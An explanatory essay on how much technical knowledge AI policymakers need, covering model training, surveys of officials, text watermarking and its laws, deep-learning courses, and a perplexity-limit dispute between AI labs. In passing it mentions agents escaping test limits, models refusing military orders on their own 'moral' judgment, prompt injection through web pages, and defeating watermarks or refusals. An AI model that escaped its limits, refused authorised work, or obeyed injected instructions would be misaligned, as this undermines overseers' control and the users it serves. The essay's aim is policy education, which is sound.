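# How much technical knowledge non-specialists need for AI strategy and policy

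## Who needs technical knowledge in AI policy, and what kinds there are

Miles Brundage (2024), a policy researcher who has worked at OpenAI and the US Department of Energy, describes AI policy as "authoritative decision-making about AI by public and private actors", together with the theory behind it. This includes decisions by governments and companies about how people may build and use AI. Many of the people who do this work are non-specialists, with no training or work experience in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Brundage's own team in 2024 included people from law, political science, economics and philosophy as well as computer science. Writers disagree about how much non-specialists have to learn about the technology, partly because policy jobs vary.

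### The jobs and their technical questions

Legislators vote on bills and question ministers and companies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills introduced by legislators in 48 US states in 2026, and in June two members of Congress released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models. Some of legislators' worries about AI raise technical questions. According to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Representative John McGuire told a congressional roundtable that AI systems might stop US forces from taking lethal action because a model had reached a "moral" conclusion. Where a model's refusal comes from and who can change it are factual questions.

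Legislative and agency staffers turn general goals into legal text. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that staffers come to him with no direction except that their boss wants to do something on AI. Kiri Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist, writes that her work in a US Senate office included analyzing the technical side of proposed AI laws, suggesting new ones, and meeting with companies, constituents and federal agencies. Unlike Wagstaff, most staffers do not have a doctorate to draw on. A typical question for them is which models a bill would cover if it applied to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and whether those models will still be the ones that matter in two years.

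Think-tank researchers write proposals for other people to adopt. Brundage warns that such papers often arrive too early, when they are too abstract to act on, or too late, after the decision has been made. A researcher proposing rules for models that anyone can download has to find out whether the developer's safeguards still work once other people have the files.

Strategists' work is less tied to particular bills. They study long-run outcomes, such as whether people will keep control of very capable AI systems, and use their findings to advise governments, companies or funders on what to do first. Much of their reasoning depends on whether a system that behaved well in every test will also behave well in situations the tests didn't cover.

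### From data to release

All of these questions concern a stage in making a model. A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. At first the parameters are random, so the output is gibberish.

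Training changes the parameters. The developer gathers trillions of tokens from web pages, books, computer code and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Software feeds passages of it to the model and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The loss measures how far off the model was. For a single token it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the passage begins "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. After each batch, the software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the average loss, and adjusts the parameter accordingly. Nobody writes facts or rules into the model by hand at this stage. This matters for anyone drafting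 a law, because the model contains no line about nerve agents that a company could look up and delete.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, for models that use all their parameters on every token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts. But it is only a proxy for what the model can do, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

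After this first stage, the model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, turns it into a usable assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then has people or other models compare pairs of answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. Developers also set the model tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test, and reinforce whatever led to success. Most refusals also come from fine-tuning, which partly answers McGuire. A model that refuses a military order does so largely because of choices about its training, whether or not anyone intended that result, and a developer can train it further. It is harder to say whether the new behaviour will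 hold in every situation.

Developers test a model before releasing it, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A company might report that its new model solves 80% of 500 programming problems where the previous one solved 60%. Testers also try to provoke harmful answers and check whether the model could help with activities such as cyberattacks. These tests cover only a sample of the inputs the model will receive from users. How it responds to the rest depends on generalisation, meaning how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A model that learned to refuse requests for weapons instructions in English may or may not refuse the same request in Zulu, and developers cannot yet reliably predict which from theory.

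Deployment comes next, when the company decides who gets the model and on what terms. Its own staff often get it first. If the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. It can also publish the model's parameters, called weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the model, fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests and run it on rented machines, and the developer cannot recall it. The answer to the think-tank researcher's question about safeguards therefore depends on the kind of release.

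A growing share of deployed models run as agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent told to fix a fault in a program reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Agents have given legislators a new kind of technical problem. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, the UK House of Commons' science committee asked the minister for AI for an update on several matters, beginning with the OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July. To judge the reply, a committee member needs some idea of what those limits were and how a program can get past them.

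### What "technical" covers

People in the field commonly sort one another into "technical" and "non-technical". Brundage dislikes the second label. It is ill-defined, he writes, people often apply it in biased or inaccurate ways to colleagues from under-represented backgrounds, and it treats a person's skills as fixed. He would rather think of technicalness as a "messy cluster of skills", and he names seven:

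- an intuitive understanding of what the best current systems can do, which comes from a lot of experimenting with them (he ranks this as the most important);
- fluency in the jargon, which comes in degrees;
- mathematics;
- general coding, at the low end some familiarity with the Python language and enough comfort with a command line to install something;
- the "lay of the land": who is working on what, what is easy or hard, and how much engineering it takes;
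- understanding of the machine-learning literature;
- understanding of machine-learning practice.

Brundage adds that nominally technical people are also weak at some of these skills. An engineer who works all day on one part of a training system may have little idea what rival companies are doing, and a lawyer who tries each new model on its release day may know how it behaves better than the engineer does. So his advice rests on diminishing returns within each skill, which mean that someone starting from zero in one gains a good deal from the basics. The list dates from April 2024, and its coding item is the most dated. He noted even then that AI was changing how much skill a given task required, and a beginner can now ask an agent to handle installation.

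Four broader kinds of knowledge emerge from the list. Practical knowledge is what people learn by using, building or training AI systems, and it includes the list's experimenting, coding and machine-learning practice. Research-level knowledge is the ability to follow and criticise current papers, including what they leave unsettled, which requires knowing the literature and usually some of the mathematics. Industry knowledge means knowing how AI companies train, test and release models and who decides what. It overlaps with Brundage's lay of the land but is harder for outsiders to get because, as he says, companies know more than anyone else about the state of the art. Conceptual knowledge is being able to explain what a technique does, what it depends on and where it fails, without having used it. Jargon is the nearest item on his list, but a person can use a term like "fine-tuning" correctly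 without being able to explain what fine-tuning changes.

Different kinds of technical knowledge help people examine a claim in different ways. Suppose a company announces that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Someone with conceptual knowledge will recognise that the refusal probably comes from fine-tuning, and will ask whether more fine-tuning could remove it. Someone with practical knowledge may have rephrased a refused request a few times and seen the model comply. Someone who knows the industry will ask who ran the tests, how long before launch, and whether anyone had the power to delay the release over a bad result. Someone who reads the research can check the paper behind the claim and notice that it tested only three methods of attack.

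### How informed officials are

There is little direct evidence on how much of any of this officials know, because surveys mostly ask how informed they feel. The clearest American figures come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,028 elected county, town and city officials, about half of them surveyed in spring 2022 and the rest a year later. Asked whether they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make a decision about AI in their post at that moment, 54% said they would not. The preprint's summary puts this at 52%, with 30% feeling adequately informed. Most respondents (57%) also thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so some may have seen no reason to prepare.

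Those answers are more than three years old and come from local government, and Hatz and colleagues caution that they may not hold for state or federal policymakers. In Britain, YouGov surveyed 108 members of Parliament in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

The larger and more recent surveys are Polish. In February and March 2025 the government asked 8,082 members of its civil service to rate their knowledge of AI. According to gov.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja w służbie publicznej*, 13% said they had none, 58% called it basic, 26% medium and 3% advanced, and four in five had taken no AI training in the previous two years. That autumn Ładna, Rosłaniec and colleagues (2026) collected 6,093 replies from central and local offices for *AI w e-administracji publicznej*. In their survey, 20% rated their knowledge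 high, 52% medium and 29% low. Staff in technical posts were more likely to choose "high" than those in non-technical posts (36% against 15%), and being a manager made no significant difference. The two surveys can't show whether knowledge improved between them, because their scales and populations differ and Ładna and colleagues say their sample is not representative.

Recent American polls measure how much policymakers use AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy. Six in ten use AI at least once a day, and 27% say it informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March poll of 40 state legislators, most of whom use AI in their work, though 38% were undecided on whether government should use it more.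 Daily use may build practical knowledge without necessarily teaching anyone how a model came to behave as it does. Averages also hide wide differences in experience. In remarks published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in June 2026, a trainer of congressional staff said that some were very comfortable with AI while others had never touched the tools. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describes similarly uneven knowledge among the members and staff of Zambia's National Assembly.

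Self-ratings are also an unreliable measure of knowledge. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) gave teachers 15 statements on which to rate themselves and 25 test questions on the same subjects, and reports that their ratings did not align with their test results. Officials may be no better at judging themselves. None of these surveys separates the four kinds of knowledge, so they cannot show what an official who feels uninformed ought to learn. Hatz and colleagues suggest that later surveys ask whether the gap is in knowledge of AI's technical side, its economics or its role in international relations.

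### Five answers

Transformer describes the aim of training for Congress as enough literacy "to know which questions to ask, which answers to distrust". Few people would dispute that goal, but there are at least five views on how to reach it. The first is that knowing the concepts and the industry is enough for most policy work. The second is that non-specialists should take a proper course in deep learning, the study of many-layered neural networks, because the basics are worth the weeks they take. The third is that people learn most by using AI systems and building things with them, which fits Brundage's emphasis on experimenting. The fourth is more demanding and holds that strategists in particular need research-level knowledge of how neural networks generalise. The fifth is that non-specialists should leave the technical content to specialists, and choose and question those specialists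 well.

These views can be combined. A staffer might learn the concepts, try every new model and still consult a specialist before a bill's text is final. The technical knowledge people need may also depend on their role. A legislator who votes on AI twice a year has less use for the research literature than a strategist whose argument depends on how a model will behave outside its tests.

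## The view that concepts and knowledge of the industry are enough

Jamie B argues for this view in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He worked as a machine-learning engineer and briefly as a researcher before turning to AI governance. He asks whether he needs a technical background to work on AI governance and answers "no, not really". He admits that he doesn't justify many of his claims, though reasons for several are easy to supply.

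### What governance work uses

Jamie B's examples of useful knowledge are all about the industry: how AI companies train, test and deploy their models, how their engineers think, and where engineers and researchers get their news. An online course in machine learning teaches none of this. Suppose a bill requires safety tests before a model's public release. Someone who knows how releases work would quickly see that the tests might come after the first real use, because a company's own staff often use a model before the public does. Someone fresh from a course could explain how training lowers the loss and still not know this. Jamie B suggests making friends with a few engineers and asking them to describe life at a lab or, with more effort, taking a job at one, technical or not.

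He does think people in governance should not be afraid to read past technical catchwords, though "not much below the surface". For example, he says a policymaker should be able to read a few papers on watermarking and learn that a watermark tags a model's output to prove that AI produced it, and that no tried and tested, reliable method exists. In his view, non-technical people go wrong when they use the word but can't name a method or say how reliable it is. He thinks reading can fix that, and he has never tried to watermark anything himself.

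The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours partly agrees with this view. Its *Technical governance* advises that many roles need less technical expertise than people assume, and that explaining concepts clearly to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier. But it also reports that most policy organisations need more staff who can read a machine-learning paper or assess a report on a model's test results. If that skill is scarce, the advice to "read a few watermarking papers" is harder to follow than it seems.

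### How a text watermark works

Watermarking is a better test of the view now than when Jamie B chose it, because in 2026 the European Union began to require it. A well-known method, the "green list", comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It works while the model is writing:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as it would without a watermark.
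2. The software converts the previous token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens (often half), and a red list.
4. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then turns all the scores into probabilities.
5. It draws the next token using those probabilities, and starts again with a new pair of lists.

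A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, one green and one red, the bonus raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. If a red word starts with a 99% probability, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it keeps a probability of at least 93%. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where the model has several plausible words to choose from.

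Detecting the watermark doesn't require the model. Anyone who has the formula for the lists can rebuild them for each position in a text and count the green tokens. The score is

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *g* is the number of green tokens and *T* the total number. Unmarked text should contain about γ*T* green tokens, and the bottom line measures how far the count usually strays from that by chance.

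With 200 tokens and a γ of 0.5, unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 130 green tokens scores about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000.

Suppose someone then rewords the passage. A replacement word is green only half the time, and it also changes the lists for the next word. Replacing about four in ten tokens at random lowers the expected green count to roughly 110 and the score to 1.4. About one unmarked passage in twelve would score that high by chance, so the result isn't evidence against anyone. Detection works much better on longer texts. The same 55% share of green tokens in a 2,000-token text would score about 4.5.

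Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their method on 200-token news-style passages generated by a small open model. Without editing, 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold. Most of those that failed were passages where the model had few likely next words, typically because it was reproducing memorised human text.

### How reliable watermarks are now

A later paper, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), reports that the z-score flags unmarked text more often in practice than the formula predicts. Even at the predicted rate, a detector run on a million human essays would wrongly flag about 30. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, see a growing gap between what regulators expect and what the methods can do, and warn that companies may end up with "symbolic compliance".

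Companies have nonetheless put text watermarks into everyday use. Google DeepMind published a method called SynthID-Text in 2024, after testing it on part of its Gemini traffic, and Anthropic adopted a version of it in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude models have always chosen at random between equally good words. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words supply the randomness, so anyone with the key can check whether a text fits the pattern.

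The weaknesses are much the same as the green list's. Short passages contain too few word choices, and facts and computer code often allow only one right word. Light editing probably leaves the mark in place, according to Anthropic, but a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result also shows only that Claude was probably involved, which is less than people may assume. If a novelist writes a chapter in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English text carries the full watermark because Claude chose every English word. The detector would correctly identify Claude's involvement, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that a machine wrote the chapter.

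Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The test has the model copy a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words. If the model is watermarked, the word it favours should change with the digits. Desyatirikov saw this shift in a small open model he had watermarked himself, but found no such shift in Fable across ten different set-ups.

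The watermark could still have been there. SynthID-Text switches off when a run of tokens has appeared before, so that repeated phrases don't distort the text. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, copying digits from the prompt turns off the watermark exactly where the test looks for it. Desyatirikov showed that this could happen on the open model, but couldn't say whether it happens on Claude.

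He then redesigned the test and found a shift on Fable but none on two other Claude models, which according to Anthropic had no watermark at that point. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on particular digits, which broke a condition he had set in advance, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. A separate check found a shift of about the same size in an open model with no watermark. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift, which he takes as some evidence of a real watermark.

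Jamie B's second lesson, that there is no tried and tested, reliable method, is therefore too sweeping for 2026. Text watermarks are widely used, and published results suggest they work well on long, freely worded text that nobody has rewritten, if the person checking has the key.

### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read and detect. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, while older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that companies need not mark content that was already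 in circulation before August.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the law. Signatories generally put two marks on images, audio and video: digitally signed information attached to the file, and a watermark in the content itself. Free-form text has nowhere to attach such information, so one mark is enough. The code calls for a watermark on any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, though it notes that watermarks may be less reliable in shorter passages than in very long ones. To compensate, companies may restrict access to the detector to verified experts.

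Companies have moved at different speeds. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI still watermarked mainly images and audio (*Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*).

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as the EU duty, is narrower. It covers images, video and audio but not text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), an amendment called SB 1000 became law on 30 September, with immediate effect. It extends the act from AI systems with more than a million monthly users to systems of any size that the Californian public can use. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label. They must still embed a hidden one, as far as is technically feasible, and it must now be "permanent or extraordinarily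 difficult to remove". They must also provide a free tool for checking it.

To judge these duties, a policymaker needed to understand how a watermark is added and detected. The worked example above has 200 tokens, right at the EU code's cut-off, and anyone who has followed its arithmetic can see that a watermark on a text of that length may be easy to detect if the text is unedited and gone after moderate rewording. The duty therefore helps people who want to be honest about where a text came from, but it won't stop a student who is determined to cheat. A negative result also doesn't show that a human wrote the text, and each company needs its own detector because each has its own key. Since the software adds the green-list mark while it picks tokens, someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that step.

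Almost all of this is in the first few pages of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' paper or follows from them. Jamie B is right that reading a few papers would be enough to decide whether to vote for Article 50(2) or how to improve it. Some of the mathematics is hard, but a reader can skip it and still follow the method.

Enforcing the duty, however, takes research-level knowledge or a colleague who has it. Until there are recognised tests for watermarks, the European Commission's code lets companies rely on their own documented testing, which national authorities can review. The reviewing official has to ask whether the company used realistic passages and tried rewording them, and whether its false-alarm rate comes from real text or just from a formula. Desyatirikov found that two of his own redesigned tests passed their checks on an open model and then failed on Claude. An official who had read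 three papers might well have accepted either test.

### Courses built on this view

Much of the training for officials and people entering the field assumes, as Jamie B does, that they need to understand AI but not build it. The shortest form is a primer on a single topic, such as Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, which covers watermarking. It explains what makes a good detection tool, how watermarks measure up on technical and policy grounds, and who should run the systems behind them. A staffer who read it before a hearing would have most of the knowledge Jamie B asks for on watermarking.

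Two US programmes teach government staff about AI without expecting them to train a model. Stanford University's boot camp for congressional staff lasts about three days and consists mostly of sessions with researchers and people from industry. The AI Training Act of 2022 requires the government to train executive-branch employees who buy and manage technology, on topics including how AI works, what it can do for agencies and what risks it brings.

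People who want to work on AI policy full time can go further. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a selective course called Frontier AI Governance, which takes six days full time or can be spread out alongside a job. It covers the state of the most advanced AI, the main debates about governing it and ways into the field. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025) describes a follow-on for people who have already done an introduction. It has eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading, followed by a three-week project. Only one session is mainly technical, on the problem of keeping AI systems under control. The others cover subjects such as disinformation, warfare, comparative policy and international coordination.

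The evidence that these courses work is weak. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot's partly because its alumni have gone on to work at think tanks such as RAND and on the policy teams of AI companies. But the course selects its students, so some of them would probably have got those jobs anyway. Kambar and colleagues report that their pilot group had engaging discussions and wrote "novel and insightful" papers, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the students could spot a false claim about, say, a watermark. A short test before and after the course, with a few misleading summaries to correct, would be easy to run and would give organisers much better evidence.

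The EU could have set a standard through Article 4 of the AI Act, which deals with "AI literacy". It originally obliged organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff knew enough about those systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms.

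Article 4 therefore sets no hours, syllabus or exam, though the Commission has to publish practical examples and a board of national representatives has to recommend common objectives. The duty concerns operating and using AI, so a ministry that gives its staff a chatbot has to support their training, but the article does not require a member of parliament to understand watermarks before voting on rules about them.

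### Spotting a wrong summary

People who know only the concepts depend on other people's summaries, but they can sometimes tell when one is wrong. Axios reported that text might carry a detectable mark even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it. A reader who knows that the mark consists of the model's word choices should wonder why proofreading and translation are in the same list. Anthropic explained two days later that a translation carries the watermark, while light proofreading may change too few words for it to register. The same reader, told that watermark detection is "98% accurate", would ask how long the passages were and whether anyone had edited them.

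Concepts and knowledge of the industry are not enough to catch other mistakes. A briefing might say that a watermark detector wrongly flags three people in 100,000. That figure follows from the formula, but the real rate is higher. Nothing in the concept of a watermark suggests this, and the correction is in the appendix to a later paper on a different kind of model. Or the briefing might say that an independent test found no watermark in Claude's text, so Anthropic must be breaking its promise. A careful reader might suspect the test, but would have to read Desyatirikov's paper to learn how it can miss a watermark that is there.

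Jamie B would presumably reply that this is why he tells people to read papers and not just summaries. That's a fair reply for a think-tank researcher who can spend a week on one topic. But a legislative staffer with 40 topics and a hearing in a few days will read the summary, which is safe only if someone in the office, or someone the office trusts, has read the paper.

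## The view that a deep-learning course is worth taking

A staffer who has to trust other people's summaries could instead learn enough machine learning to read the papers. The case for a course is that a few ideas, such as loss and test data, come up in many technical disputes, so learning them should be useful for years.

### Three months of study

In about 2021, a German law student named Leonie paused her degree to study programming, statistics and machine learning. She wanted to work on AI governance but kept getting lost in its papers, she explains in *How to get technological knowledge on AI/ML (for non-tech people)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. "Neural networks" and "algorithms" didn't mean much to her, and the sight of a Σ could confuse her completely. She spent about a month on each subject, studying almost full time alongside a part-time research job.

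She learned Python from a beginners' book and then a paid course that she later thought she probably hadn't needed. She found the recommended statistics books too hard, so she took two online courses instead. She spent the last month on a popular online course by Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. Its exercises then used a different programming language, Octave, so her month of Python only partly prepared her for it.

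She also decided against a semester of computer science at a university, which would have been mostly basic mathematics and hardware. She didn't use the standard textbook because it had more than a thousand pages and she doubted she could sit at a desk with it for months. She skipped a separate mathematics course too, and had to stop only once, in the second week of Ng's course, to look up calculus with vectors and matrices.

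When she went back to governance papers, she could follow references to techniques such as supervised learning (training on examples that come with the right answer) and problems such as overfitting. The statistics made her own research more solid. But she guesses that a non-technical person can find most of the relevant knowledge in governance papers and the two overviews she had read at the start, a US Department of Defense guide for non-technical military staff and a blog series called *Machine Learning for Humans*. She thinks the rest of the three months added something, though she isn't sure how much, and compares it to the difference between knowing a thing in theory and having experienced it.

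That is a lukewarm verdict from someone who finished the course and enjoyed much of it. It is also only one case, and she says she knows nobody with the same goal who took another route. *more recommendations for non technical readings on ai*, another post on the forum, describes a less happy case. The writer spent a few months learning Python, reading blog posts and building a toy project, but several years later could say no more than a sentence or two about the methods.

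### What a first course teaches

Ng's course covered machine learning in general, including neural networks. Deep-learning courses, such as the five-part series Ng launched in 2017, cover a fairly standard list of topics, some of which are far more useful for policy than others.

A deep-learning course starts with loss, a number that measures a model's error, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Students usually begin with a single parameter, *w*. If the loss is (*w* − 3)² and *w* starts at 0, the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. The slope is negative, so increasing *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a language model repeats this step many times, adjusting billions of parameters at once. Students who do this exercise learn that training improves whatever the loss measures,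 which may not be what the developer wanted. If a company trains a model on ratings from people who can't check its answers, the model may learn to produce answers that only look right. A regulator who understands this can ask exactly what the company was rewarding.

Backpropagation is the method for calculating all the slopes in one pass backwards through the network. Many students find it the hardest part of the course, and no policy question requires anyone to derive it. Backpropagation does help explain the six operations in the rule of thumb for training compute, but a staffer can learn that explanation in a minute. Running the network forwards takes about two operations, and the backward pass takes about four more.

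Students then learn to split their data into a training set, which they use to train the model, and a test set, which they use only to score it. This helps them decide whether to believe a reported score, one of the most common questions in policy. They also learn about overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training data and does worse on new data. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training set but starts to rise on the test set. This idea can help an official handling a privacy complaint, since a model that has memorised a passage may repeat someone's address. The textbook account of overfitting fits very large networks poorly, though, and a course that stops there can leave people overconfident.

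Image networks slide small filters across a picture to pick out edges, then combine the edges into shapes. They are worth understanding for someone who works on facial recognition or medical scans. Older sequence networks read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers have replaced these older networks in nearly all large language models, and it is hard to name a current policy question that requires understanding them.

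Transformers deserve more time. For each token, the network calculates how relevant every earlier token is and draws information from the relevant ones, a step called attention. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of tokens to compare and one of 2,000 has about two million, which is part of the reason long documents cost more to process. It matters more for policy that everything reaches the model as one stream of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page that an agent has just opened. The basic design does not strictly separate instructions from material to be read. Someone who knows this will be wary of a company that promises its agent can never obey instructions hidden in a web page.

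Tuning means trying different step sizes, network sizes and other settings, and keeping the version that scores best. This affects how far the winning score can be trusted. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 100 problems each, and every version has a true success rate of 70% on that kind of problem. If their mistakes are independent, the best one will typically score 78 or 79 by luck alone. Careful developers therefore choose the winner using one set of data and report its score on another.

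Coding exercises run through the whole course and take up much of its time. They build some practical knowledge but don't directly help answer any policy question.

The biggest gap in these courses is what happens to a language model after pretraining, its first stage of training. Many first courses leave out reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks with checkable results. Ng's revised machine-learning course includes it, but students use it to land a simulated spacecraft. The gap matters in a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic that began in November 2026, although first courses cover much of the rest of the argument.

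### Perplexity

The dispute is about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and gives the three correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and that each word is one token. The loss on each word is then:

- −ln(1/2) = 0.693
- −ln(1/4) = 1.386
- −ln(1/8) = 2.079

The average loss is 1.386. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and *e*^1.386 is about 4. A model that always split its probability equally between four words, including the correct one, would get the same score. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every correct word a probability of 100%.

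People often quote the average loss and call it log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the same calculation to explain a chart OpenAI had just published. Someone who missed the "log" would think OpenAI's models had a perplexity below 1, which is impossible.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) justifies next-word prediction as a measure of intelligence by pointing out that a predictor is equivalent to a compressor, a program that stores text in less space. A word to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, one at 1/4 takes two bits and one at 1/8 takes three. The three words in the example need six bits, or two each on average, which again gives a perplexity of 2² = 4. To compress a large and varied collection of text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and how arguments usually go.

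### OpenAI's proposal

In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI companies. OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, the company has measured it on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The figure for GPT-4 comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns follow by arithmetic, and the last is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

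| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The differences look tiny because much of a computer program is easy to predict, so the average moves slowly even when a model gets much better at the difficult parts. The numbers also can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki himself says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

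He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. One milestone he suggests is finding a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

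A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a basis for regulation partly because it indicates a model's loss. A perplexity limit would use the loss directly, so a company couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, gave the company's answer on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 set out in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

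The most damaging problem is that the score does not reflect reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to a wider gap between GPT-4o and o3, which scored 149 with roughly the same loss. The clearest example is GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

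Don't Worry About the Vase reports that pretraining scores on OpenAI's chart barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models people used improved enormously in that time. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note more generally that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a particular task.

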